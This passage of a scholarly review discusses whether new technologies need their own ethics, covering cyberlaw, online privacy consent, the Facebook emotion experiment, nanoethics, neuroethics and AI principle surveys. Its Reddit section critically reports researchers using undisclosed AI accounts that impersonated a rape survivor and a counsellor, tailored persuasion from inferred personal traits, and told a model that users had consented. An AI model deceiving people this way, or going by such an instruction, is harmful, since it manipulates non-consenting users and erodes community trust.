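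Two years later, Jack Goldsmith answered the argument about borders in *Against Cyberanarchy*. He imagines a Seattle company that sells a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to one customer in Singapore and another in London, without knowing where either lives. The sales may break Singapore's pornography law and an English consumer law, and infringe an English copyright. Companies that trade across borders had already faced similar predicaments for decades. Some London reinsurers, for example, had agreed among themselves not to sell certain kinds of cover to American insurers. The agreement was legal in England, but the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to it because it had substantial effects in the United States.

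Goldsmith also separates two kinds of law that Johnson and Post had treated as one. Default laws, such as many contract rules, apply unless the parties agree otherwise, while mandatory laws, such as criminal law, apply regardless. Self-government makes sense for default laws but much less for mandatory ones, which often protect outsiders. The members of an online forum can agree on how to settle their own quarrels, but they can't waive the rights of an outsider they defame.

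This is a strong reply to the claim that national law cannot reach the internet, and Goldsmith did not claim more than that. He took no position on whether any particular regulation was wise, and he expected the internet to change the law, as the telegraph and telephone had. He was perhaps too relaxed about notice, accepting that people who deal across borders often cannot know in advance which country's law will govern them. Someone with a home page usually can't pay lawyers to manage that risk, as a reinsurer can.

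### What cyberspace could teach

Lawrence Lessig, who had attended Easterbrook's talk, agreed that governments could regulate cyberspace but thought it deserved study anyway. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) lists four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and architecture, meaning the way the physical world is built. Online, software and hardware take the place of architecture, and Lessig calls them code. A chat room on America Online, for example, admitted at most 23 people. Users probably took this limit as a given, but a programmer had chosen it and could as easily have set it higher.

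His best examples support Deborah Johnson's point that norms can depend on physical conditions nobody had to mention. If a guard wrote down your name at the door of a shop and an employee followed you around, timing how long you looked at each shelf, you would notice and could leave. An online shop can collect the same information without your noticing. A shopkeeper who must not sell pornography to children can usually see who is a child, but someone running a website in 1999 could not.

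That is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to carry existing norms over unchanged. Lessig answered that cyberspace has no fixed nature, so people can rewrite the code to support the rule. Texas has since required such a change for pornography, with a law that makes sites check their visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025.

Lessig thought this taught a general lesson about law. A government can hide a policy in architecture, where voters may not recognise it as policy. His offline example is a federal rule that stopped doctors in publicly funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as an option. A patient might easily take the doctor's silence for medical advice. With this lesson, Lessig answers Easterbrook by Easterbrook's own standard, that courses should illuminate the entire law. Lessig's own-ethics claim is also modest, because one can study the internet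 closely without supposing that it began with no rules.

The dispute led to a more general idea, technological exceptionalism, the view that some technologies are so new that they need special law. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) uses the legal scholar Ryan Calo's definition: a technology is exceptional if its arrival requires systematic legal change to preserve, or if necessary displace, a society's existing balance of values. Jones argues that no technology has ever qualified. If a technology's features drove legal change, she reasons, the same sequence should follow wherever people introduced it: the technology strains society, existing law falls short, and new law repairs the damage. She looks at printing, cameras, computers, the internet and drones, and finds a much messier and more political history.

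Her test works well against the belief that technology dictates law. It is less decisive against Calo's definition, because two countries can face the same gap and fill it differently, or start with different values. Jones is more persuasive about who calls a technology new, and when. At a 2016 workshop on driverless cars, industry representatives pointed out that ordinary cars already had cruise control and could park themselves, while others talked about upheavals in work, traffic and insurance. Everybody seemed to understand that only a new technology would need new rules. Companies can also argue the other way, that a technology is too new to regulate yet.

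### A fresh contract at every website

By 2011 few people still defended the idea of cyberspace as a separate country, but a version of it survived in how American companies and regulators handled privacy. Under notice-and-consent, a website publishes a policy describing what it collects and who else may receive it, and a visitor who keeps using the site counts as having agreed. The process starts again at the next website, with different terms. A company may also change its policy and announce the change in the policy itself, so a careful visitor would have to keep rereading it.

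The approach is attractive because it seems to give people control over their information and treats that information as part of a price that buyers can accept or refuse. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, thinks that better-written policies won't fix it. A policy that described every flow of data would be too long and complicated to understand, while a short one would leave out details that matter, such as what the site's business partners may do with the data. She calls this the transparency paradox. There was already a lot to describe. One list from April 2011 had 2,766 entries for advertising servers alone, and a cooking blog she mentions had seventeen trackers.

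Defenders of notice-and-consent can point out that patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand. Nissenbaum replies that the form is only a small part of what protects them. Patients also rely on doctors' long training, on licensing and professional codes, and on a system with some interest in their welfare. Online, users click to consent without these other protections.

She objects more deeply to the assumption that the internet is "virgin territory", where each pair of parties must settle its terms from the beginning. People do their banking in a branch, by phone or on a website, and she sees no reason the privacy rules should vary with the medium. A bank's website also records things that a branch never did, such as the pages a customer clicked on and the customer's IP address (the number that identifies a connection). Nissenbaum would hold these records to the standards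 that already guide financial privacy, even if the people who wrote those standards never thought of such records. She treats online tax returns the same way. In 1925 the US Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, compared filing a return to confiding in one's lawyer, because taxpayers are honest when they trust that the government will keep their information to itself, and that reason also applies to whatever a tax website records.

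These are claims about which rules ought to apply. The law doesn't always match them, and where it doesn't, customers have less protection. A 1988 statute protected video rental shops' records, and Nissenbaum was unsure whether it covered companies that rented films online, though she thought it should. The year after she wrote this, a federal court in California held that it could cover the streaming service Hulu.

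The context of web search is less obvious. Nissenbaum compares it to a library catalogue, because people use both for research, and concludes that search histories should be strictly confidential. Many public libraries promptly delete their borrowing records. But people also use search engines to shop, and a shop may keep a record of what its customers bought. The right comparison depends on what someone is searching for, and the search company can't always tell. Nissenbaum finds no existing rule about the traces visitors leave on a politician's website where citizens can reply, so she reasons from the site's purpose. If it exists to encourage frank political discussion, its owner should not sell those traces.

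Regulators took some notice. According to Nextgov's *The philosopher whose fingerprints are all over the FTC's new approach*, the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 privacy report used the word "context" 85 times, though that doesn't show how much companies changed.

### Facebook's experiment

Rules for experiments on people were already decades old when researchers first ran one on a social network. Researchers had to ask for informed consent, and a review board usually had to approve the study first. The Association of Internet Researchers published guidance for online research in 2002.

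In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people catch emotions from what their friends post. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the experiment ran. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its selection of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had posts hidden at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

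Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. When the feed contained fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it contained fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. These effects are tiny, and changes in vocabulary may not match changes in how people felt.

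Most of the outcry was about consent. The paper stated that everyone who joins Facebook accepts its Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research." This applied notice-and-consent to a field where consent already had a stricter meaning. Laboratory volunteers normally learn that they are in a study and that they may leave it. Nobody in the Facebook experiment learned either, and the policy in force that January did not mention research, a word Facebook added four months later.

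The Common Rule, the main set of American rules for research on people, did not stop the study because it applies chiefly to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and Facebook was a private company. Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, told Retraction Watch that the data had presumably existed before the researchers applied to the board. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so it is odd to treat the Cornell pair as having merely received somebody else's data.

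The journal's own policy was to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), which acknowledged that Facebook had no obligation to follow it. Verma still worried that the company's methods had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

John Noble, a retired researcher who had attended meetings of the group behind the Belmont Report, told Relias Media's *Special Report* that a system based on a 1970s model had become unwieldy even for traditional research. He may be right, but the gap that left Facebook outside the federal rules existed before social media. A company that tested advertisements on shoppers in 1985 with its own money would usually have been outside those rules too.

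Facebook's better defence is that this was not research in the ordinary sense. The News Feed always left things out, because friends post more than anyone can read, and Facebook constantly tested new ways of choosing what to show. If it had run the same test to improve the product and published nothing, few people would have heard of it. So the dispute is partly about whether the experiment counts as research or product testing. That is easier to decide because the study appeared in a scientific journal and claimed informed consent. A company that wants credit for research can reasonably be held to the rules of research. It is harder to say whether Facebook should also need permission for its everyday tests.

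### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The second experiment is a simpler case because the researchers knew which rules they were breaking. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there without saying that an AI had written them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 such comments.

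The moderators told their members about the experiment in April 2025, in a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Some of the accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model had guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the first could tailor its arguments. The users had not consented to this, but the instructions to the second model, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said that they had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics.

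In the draft results, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human members, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

The forum banned undisclosed AI-generated comments, and Reddit's own rules forbade misleading impersonation. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its opinions were not legally binding. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on diseases and on the workings of the human body, which probably explains why a study of persuasion needed only advice. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones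 without going back to the committee.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They had also checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The moderators answered that "it has not been done before" was no excuse. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not agreed. This is safer but less informative, because it can't show whether the people who wrote the original posts would have changed their minds.

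This is an old argument in psychology, where a study often fails if its subjects know its purpose. In 1954 Leon Festinger and his colleagues sent observers, some with invented stories, into a small group that was expecting the end of the world. The American Psychological Association's code now permits deception only if the study has significant value and could not work without it, and it requires researchers to explain the deception to participants as early as they can. It also prohibits deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. The code did not bind the Zurich team, but it addresses nearly every point of their argument. Posting an invented account of rape to strangers who may be survivors would be hard to justify under the code.

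AI did change the scale, since a small team could write personalised replies to hundreds of strangers. It also threatened trust across the forum. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The forum's own ban addressed this harm directly, but rules for human subjects deal poorly with it because they mostly protect individuals rather than communities.

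The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important, but the researchers then decided not to publish. By the end of April, Reddit was preparing legal demands and the university had promised to investigate. The moderators said they would have refused to allow the experiment, and the university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

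## Why does the framing return with each new technology?

In the early 2000s, people argued about nanotechnology and brain science much as they had argued about computers and cyberspace. Some scholars wanted a separate ethics for each, and others replied that medicine and genetics had already raised the same questions. The technologies have little in common, so the framing probably returns partly because of the people who promote, criticise and study them.

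### Nanoethics

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and its products include computer chips, coatings and drugs. Litton (2007), in *“Nanoethics”? What's New?*, quoted calls for new moral thinking about it, including one for "a radical change in the way we address ethical issues." Litton replied that a special ethical framework for nanotechnology was impossible and unnecessary. Medicine, biotechnology and genetics had already raised the predicted problems, and solving them would again mean balancing values such as autonomy and fairness. Litton thought ethicists should concentrate on safety and the environment for now.

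Safety was also one of the main arguments for a separate field of nanoethics. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) reports that Fritz Allhoff and Patrick Lin argued in 2006 that the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials needed dedicated attention. Allhoff was more doubtful in *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics* (2007). He argued that nanoethics could only be as coherent as nanotechnology, and questioned how coherent nanotechnology was.

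A substance can be more reactive as tiny particles than in larger pieces, and the particles may pass from the blood into the brain. Regulators struggled with this because their safety rules took no account of particle size. This gap in the rules is a policy vacuum in Moor's sense, but toxicologists and regulators could work on it without a new moral theory.

### Neuroethics

Neuroethics officially began in May 2002, when about 150 scientists, doctors, lawyers and others met in San Francisco with money from the Dana Foundation, which supports brain research. According to *Neuroethics: the pursuit of transforming medical ethics in scientific ethics*, the journalist William Safire, who helped organise the meeting, announced that neuroethics had been born. The proceedings, the Dana Foundation's *Neuroethics: Mapping the Field*, include a talk on cyborgs and the sense of self, but also talks on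 drug research and Alzheimer's disease, which were already familiar subjects in medical ethics.

In *Neuroethics beyond genethics* (2007), the philosopher Adina Roskies admitted that there were practical reasons to think twice about a separate field, but argued that neuroethics deserved recognition because it confronts new questions. Roskies had earlier divided the subject into the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics. The first includes problems that other medical research also raises, such as what to tell a volunteer whose brain scan happens to show a tumour. The second has a better claim to be new, because discoveries about how brains make moral judgements might change how we understand ethics.

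Erik Parens and Josephine Johnston, of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, were more cautious. Parens had spoken at the San Francisco conference. In 2007 they published an article about the problems of tying ethics to "hot new science and technology", and restated its main points in *Response by Erik Parens & Josephine Johnston* (2008). They called it "not unreasonable" to speak of neuroethics or nanoethics, but warned that people who did so risked repeating work bioethics had already done and exaggerating both what the science can teach us about who we are and what bioethics research can do.

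The editor of the journal *Neuroethics* defended the field differently in a reply to Mind Hacks' *Against neuroethics* (2011). The editor conceded that people in other fields could discuss all the field's topics, but thought they would often do it badly. For instance, a neuroscientist who makes claims about free will also needs to know some philosophy. This is a good argument for a journal even if none of the questions is new.

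*Neuroethics 1995–2012* (Leefmann, Levallois and Hildt, 2016) used keywords to sort 1,925 publications by topic. The field's output grew markedly, but most of the issues predated the field. Psychiatric and degenerative brain diseases were the largest topic, with 342 articles, while only 59 were about enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve healthy brains. The neuroscience of ethics, the part with the best claim to be new, had hardly any connection to the ethics of neuroscience, which weakens Roskies's case.

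The growth figures are less certain than the topics. The team began collecting in 2006 and included older papers it judged relevant, whether or not their authors had used the word "neuroethics".

By 2009 some bioethicists were tired of naming a new field of ethics for each new technology. The Center for American Progress reported that a study from the Hastings Center and the Woodrow Wilson Center had suggested a single ethics of emerging technologies, because the fields were converging and raised the same questions about physical harm and unfair distribution.

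### Novelty and precedent

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who studied science and technology policy, had made a similar suggestion in 2007. They thought there might be no specific nanoethics, but there was certainly an ethics of new and emerging science and technology, meaning a stock of arguments that people reuse for each new technology.

Promoters usually start the exchange by announcing a revolution, because a revolution attracts money and political support. In 2004 a US under-secretary of commerce said that nanotechnology could let the blind see and the deaf hear, and that trying to halt it would be unethical. Critics agree that the technology is new but conclude that nobody knows what it will do. The campaign organisation ETC Group, for example, called in 2003 for a moratorium on producing nanoparticles.

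The promoters' talk of revolution has now given their opponents an argument, so promoters often play down the novelty. They point out that nanoparticles have always been present in soot and are also found in diesel exhaust. This comparison reassures people and presses them to be consistent, since anyone who accepts the old thing should apparently accept the new one. Critics can reverse the comparison and argue that if we worry about the toxicity of carbon nanotubes, perhaps we should worry more about exhaust fumes too.

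A second pair of arguments is about morality itself. Promoters say that people will get used to the technology, as they did to contraception and test-tube babies. Critics reply that getting used to it is the danger, because each step makes the next one easier to accept. Dutch law banned creating embryos for research but required a review after five years, in case moral views had changed.

Swierstra and Rip supported their account with examples but did not count how often debates follow this course. Their account fits some later cases well. At the 2016 workshop on driverless cars, industry representatives pointed to cruise control when discussion turned to new rules. Shelley-Egan and De Jong see the pattern again in quantum technology, which its supporters call a potential "game-changer" although lasers and MRI scanners have long relied on quantum physics. They warn against a "novelty trap"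 and also against a "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a real change as a repeat of old concerns.

If both sides claim novelty and precedent when it suits them, neither claim is good evidence by itself. When critics of the uncharted-territory framing hold a chatbot company to the rules of therapy, they are arguing from precedent, and someone still has to check whether the comparison is good.

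### From computer ethics to AI ethics

Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, reviewed the literature of both fields. In 1985, the editor of the journal issue that carried Moor's essay expected the central question to be whether computers should replace people in tasks that need judgement. Other topics at the time included privacy, computer crime and responsibility for computer errors. Stahl found that AI ethicists continue or echo many of these discussions, and that the topics of the two fields are highly consistent.

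Ownership was an exception. Computer ethicists had argued a great deal about who should own code and data, and by 2021 Stahl thought services such as Netflix and iTunes had more or less settled part of that dispute. Authors and newspapers have since revived it by suing AI companies for training models on their work.

The two fields differ more in their methods and influence. Computer ethicists mostly used general moral theories about duties, consequences or character, while AI ethicists have relied heavily on lists of principles modelled on those of medicine. Legislators also pay far more attention to AI than they did to computers in general. Stahl also notes that computer ethicists kept asking whether their field was needed. AI ethicists mostly assume that AI is important enough to need such a field.

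Stahl compared topics and arguments, not citations, so we can't infer from the overlap whether AI ethicists took these topics from the older field or arrived at them independently. But the overlap makes it unlikely that new questions were the main reason for starting again under a new name.

### Money for ethics

The US Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set aside first 3% and later 5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Other programmes followed its example. A 2003 US law on nanotechnology called for research on its ethical and social effects. From 2006 to 2009 the European Commission funded DEEPEN, a project on the ethics of nanotechnology. Shelley-Egan, who took part in DEEPEN, now works at a Dutch centre for quantum technology and society, which the country's National Growth Fund pays for.

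These arrangements are well documented, and they give scholars a reason to organise their work by technology. A philosopher who wants to study privacy can get money for genetic privacy one decade and quantum privacy the next. Some people even used spending as an argument for a new field. *Nanoethics: In Search of Legitimation* (Ferrari, 2010), a review of the debate, reports four arguments that Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, had identified for giving nanotechnology its own ethics. One was that so much money had been spent on it.

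It is harder to show that funding makes scholars exaggerate novelty. Shelley-Egan and De Jong think funding gives scholars an incentive to exaggerate, but both work on projects about quantum technology and argue that its ethics will mostly continue older debates. Parens's curriculum vitae, published by the Hastings Center (2023), lists a video project on genetics that ELSI money supported in the late 1990s. A scholarship in AI ethics supported Mussgnug's work on the 2025 paper. So funders do support people who doubt that a technology is new moral ground, at least once a field exists. Funding explains why each technology gets its own ethics much better than why anyone would think that no rules apply.

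### Journals and posts

Once a field has a name, people can make a career in it. Müller describes how this happened in computer ethics. When universities made ethics part of their computer science degrees, they needed teachers, and the teachers needed textbooks. Specialised journals followed, including *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 1995 and *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1999. In neuroethics, Judy Illes, who gave a Tanner Lecture on the subject, helped found a society and held a research chair in the field.

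The dates suggest that journals and academic posts did more to keep these fields going than to start them. The San Francisco conference took place in 2002, before the founding of the Neuroethics Society in 2006 and the journal *Neuroethics* in 2008. Researchers may also have had a less self-interested reason to want separate journals. As far as Müller could tell, leading philosophy journals such as *Mind* and *Ethics* had never published a paper on digital ethics, so researchers in the field needed somewhere else to publish.

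A journal can also last longer than the idea behind it. In the first issue of *NanoEthics*, in 2007, Swierstra and Rip questioned whether the journal's subject existed. The journal kept its title but later changed its subtitle from one about technologies at the nanoscale to *Studies of New and Emerging Technologies*.

### What companies gain

Companies have an interest in how people talk about the ethics of their products. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reports that business leaders feared a public rejection of nanotechnology like the European opposition to genetically modified food. They had good reason to welcome an ethics discussion that might prevent such a rejection.

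Rodrigo Ochigame made a more serious accusation about AI in a 2019 article for *The Intercept*. Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. He distinguished three possibilities: no legal regulation, with companies following voluntary principles; moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments but does little harm to profits; and restrictive regulation that limits or bans some uses. In Ochigame's view, the industry supports the first two, opposes the third, and paid for academic work that made the first two look sufficient.

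Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robots, similarly concludes in Public Seminar's *The Rise of AI Ethics* that ethics efforts like those at Google are "clear attempts to avoid any real legally binding regulation." When Google bought the AI company DeepMind, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board, but the public learned almost nothing about its members or work. Google later published ethical principles while its employees were protesting a military contract.

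Ochigame saw some of this from the inside and quoted emails, so the article is better evidence than speculation about motives, though it covers only part of the field. Asaro mostly infers motives from what companies did. The record supports the claim that companies preferred voluntary principles to laws. But a company can prefer them without believing, or telling anyone, that AI has no moral rules yet. Arguing that existing law is enough may work just as well.

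### Critics who believe the advertising

Critics who gain nothing from the technology can also spread the framing. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about what a technology can do but presents the effects as harmful instead of good. For instance, a company tells advertisers that it can steer what people want, and its critics then warn that it controls our minds, although neither has shown that the method works very well.

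The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related complaint about nanoethics in 2007. He thought ethicists were wasting their limited time on imagined future devices while neglecting what laboratories were actually doing. Others replied that ethics has to look ahead to influence a technology before people build it. In *Efforts against stem cell hype stuck in the logic of overpromising?*, Pichl (2023) argued that scholars had paid too little attention to how ethics itself helps create hype.

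Vinsel argues from examples, and the argument depends on the promoters being wrong. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies it to the 2023 warnings about AI risk, and contrasts the attention they received with the neglect of earlier critics who wrote about discrimination and surveillance. The complaint about attention may be fair, but AI systems have since done many things that sceptics dismissed as hype at the time, and a critic who repeats a promoter's accurate forecast is not exaggerating.

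### A convenient belief

Mussgnug's explanation is that the idea of AI as separate moral territory is "strikingly opportune" for both developers and scholars. It lets a developer build a medical system one day and advise on an accounting system the next without learning the rules of either profession. An ethicist can likewise advise hospitals, banks and schools without knowing any of them well, and can publish those institutions' long-standing norms as discoveries about AI. Mussgnug, a philosopher, admits that the prospect of conquering new territory "flatters our disciplinary ego."

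This sounds right, but Mussgnug offers no interviews or survey to show that developers or ethicists adopt the belief because it is convenient. People may also have come to it another way, as Mussgnug partly acknowledges. The founders of AI wanted to build machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, and Mussgnug grants that such machines might require us to rethink our norms. Anyone thinking of those machines could see AI as new moral ground without having anything to gain from that belief.

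## Do AI principles treat AI as new ground?

Mussgnug sees the same belief in the lists of AI ethics principles that companies, governments and charities published in the late 2010s. Most of these lists name a few general values, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, and apply them to every kind of AI. But the people who wrote them took much of this approach from medical ethics, so they can hardly have thought they were starting from nothing.

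### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

In 1974, after the Tuskegee study became public, Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects. Its Belmont Report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Tom Beauchamp worked on the report while writing a textbook with James Childress, and they extended the approach from research to medicine as a whole. They made avoiding harm a separate, fourth principle.

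Medicine had an ethical tradition before principlism. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains that principlism arose to correct this tradition's shortcomings and gave doctors and policymakers a common moral language. In the clinic, though, doctors rarely reason directly from these principles. They rely on hospital policies and earlier cases, which already take the principles into account.

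Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) applied the four principles of medical ethics to AI in *AI4People*, a paper for a European initiative whose scientific committee Luciano Floridi chaired. They collected 47 principles from six recent documents, including a declaration from Montreal and a report by a House of Lords committee, and compared them with the four medical principles. They wrote that the four "adapt surprisingly well to the fresh ethical challenges posed by artificial intelligence."

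Floridi and his colleagues also added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does a system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). They argued that the other four principles depend on it. Unless we understand what a system does, we can't tell whether it is harming people or whether we should let it decide for us, and if it treats someone unjustly, we need to know whom to hold responsible.

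They described the problem behind this principle as "seemingly novel", because often only experts can follow how an AI system works, and sometimes not even they can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar reason for the addition, which is that an AI system, unlike a drug, can be opaque in what it does. The comparison with drugs is shaky, because doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, relying on evidence that it did. Opacity matters more when a system makes a decision about someone, such as whether to grant parole. But we object to an unexplained parole decision because we already expect officials to give reasons. Explicability therefore looks like an old expectation that some machines make harder to meet, which is close to what Deborah Johnson meant by a new species of an old problem.

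AI4People makes the own-ethics claim, since it offers a framework of principles for AI in general. It also makes a mild version of the new-issues claim, but it does not make the no-rules claim. The first of its twenty recommendations is to assess whether existing institutions, such as national civil courts, can remedy the harm that AI systems cause. Another is to develop industry-specific ways of explaining AI decisions, with help from professional associations. Two years later, *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) makes the new-issues claim more directly. It identifies seven ethical factors for socially useful AI projects, calls some "almost entirely novel to AI", and says that AI only makes others more significant.

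### Counting the guidelines

By 2019 there were enough lists of principles for people to study them statistically. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers coded the values in each document and grouped related terms, so that "explainability" and "disclosure", for example, both counted as transparency. This gave eleven principles:

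| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the first five appeared in more than half. The agreement is weaker than it looks because each heading covers so much. "Justice and fairness" includes avoiding bias, access to AI, and the right to challenge a decision. Jobin and her colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. For example, some called for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their own data.

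Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, surveyed a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries. They drew these from two public lists and a web search, and included only the five languages the team could read. They sorted the principles into 17 groups, and the most common ones were much the same as before. Only 2% of the documents offered practical tools for applying the principles, and 98% contained guidelines that were not legally binding.

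Of the 200 documents, 129 came from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Mussgnug cites this peak as evidence that interest in principles then fell sharply. Part of the apparent fall may be due to the survey's sources. It drew heavily on two existing lists, so later documents would be missing if people had stopped adding to those lists.

Nobody seems to have surveyed more guidelines since. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews from 2018 to 2024, and the largest was still the one with 200 documents. Governments still write guidelines, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added Egypt's to its online database in March 2026. But people now also count laws and policies. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a collection of 1,260 policy instruments on AI. Of the 1,233 that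 the collection's curators audited, 428 were in force and 792 were pending.

These collections can give a misleading picture of which rules apply to AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an archive of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents that directly address AI. The archive typically leaves out general laws, even those with implications for AI. That is sensible for an archive of AI policy, but anyone who took it for a complete list of the rules would overlook the general ones, as in Maner's keyboard example. Corrêa and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their own survey, which found only one guideline from Africa, although 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws.

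### Is there a "context of AI"?

Mussgnug's criticism of the principles is more specific than the charge that they are vague. Medical principles belong to a particular context, clinical care. Mussgnug argues that people who transfer the approach to AI assume there is a "context of AI" in the same sense, and so encourage the idea that AI needs new moral principles developed "from the ground up".

The second half of this charge is wrong about AI4People, which took four of its five principles from the older field of bioethics. The first half is more convincing, and the borrowing supports it. In medicine, beneficence is clearly owed to the patient. Jobin and her colleagues found that AI guidelines named customers, society, humanity, "all sentient creatures" and the planet as beneficiaries. A radiologist who uses AI to read a scan has to act for the patient's good, but a bank that uses it to assess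 a loan application has no such duty to the applicant. A principle that covers both has to leave out most of what each owes the person concerned.

Some of Mussgnug's other evidence is weaker, such as a philosophy article that discusses versions of utilitarianism "in the context of artificial intelligence". People often write "in the context of" to mean just "about", so the phrase is little evidence that the author sees AI as a separate moral domain. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is better evidence. According to UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it offers societies one "holistic" framework of values, principles and actions for dealing with AI's known and unknown effects on people, societies and the environment.

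Some guidelines, though, do start from a particular kind of work. Judging by their titles, seven of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected are about health care, courts or driving, including a joint statement by radiologists' societies in Europe and North America. Such guidance has continued to appear. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analyses eight guidelines for AI in health care, most from 2021.

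Other guidelines refer to existing law. The European Commission's expert group stated in 2019 that trustworthy AI must be lawful as well as ethical and robust. Papademas and colleagues explain "lawful" as complying with all applicable laws and regulations. According to *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026), the Australian government intended its eight principles to complement existing national regulations and practices. Jobin and her colleagues also cite six documents that call for preventing harm by complying with existing or new legislation.

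It would therefore be unfair to say that these documents claim no rules apply to AI. But a document can tell companies to obey the law and still discuss AI as though nothing else were known about how to behave in a hospital or a newsroom. The European group, for instance, required AI to be lawful but said its guidelines would not deal with that requirement. A company reading them would learn that other rules applied but would have to find out for itself which ones.

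### Why medicine may be a poor model

Mittelstadt doubts that principles can do for AI what they did for medicine, for four reasons that all concern the setting in which the principles are applied.

The first difference is that doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal and professional duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Most of them work for companies, whose main duty is to their shareholders. Hospitals need money too, and private companies develop most new drugs, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit, and that AI had no comparable framework.

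Medicine also has a long professional history, and doctors have revised their standards after scandals and as treatments and social values changed. The American Medical Association's code is now very detailed. AI developers come from many disciplines, with different habits and obligations. Mittelstadt finds the codes of the two largest computing associations short and theoretical by comparison.

His third reason is that AI developers lack tested methods for turning principles into practice. Someone has to turn a principle into a more specific norm, and then into a requirement that engineers can build. Each step involves a moral choice that needs its own justification. Universal agreement on fairness does not justify any particular way of making a system fair, and two people who endorse fairness may want incompatible things. In medicine, ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases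 help settle such disagreements.

Finally, doctors who break the rules can lose their licence, and patients can sue them for negligence. A computing association can expel a member, but the member can usually keep programming because the work requires no licence. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students.

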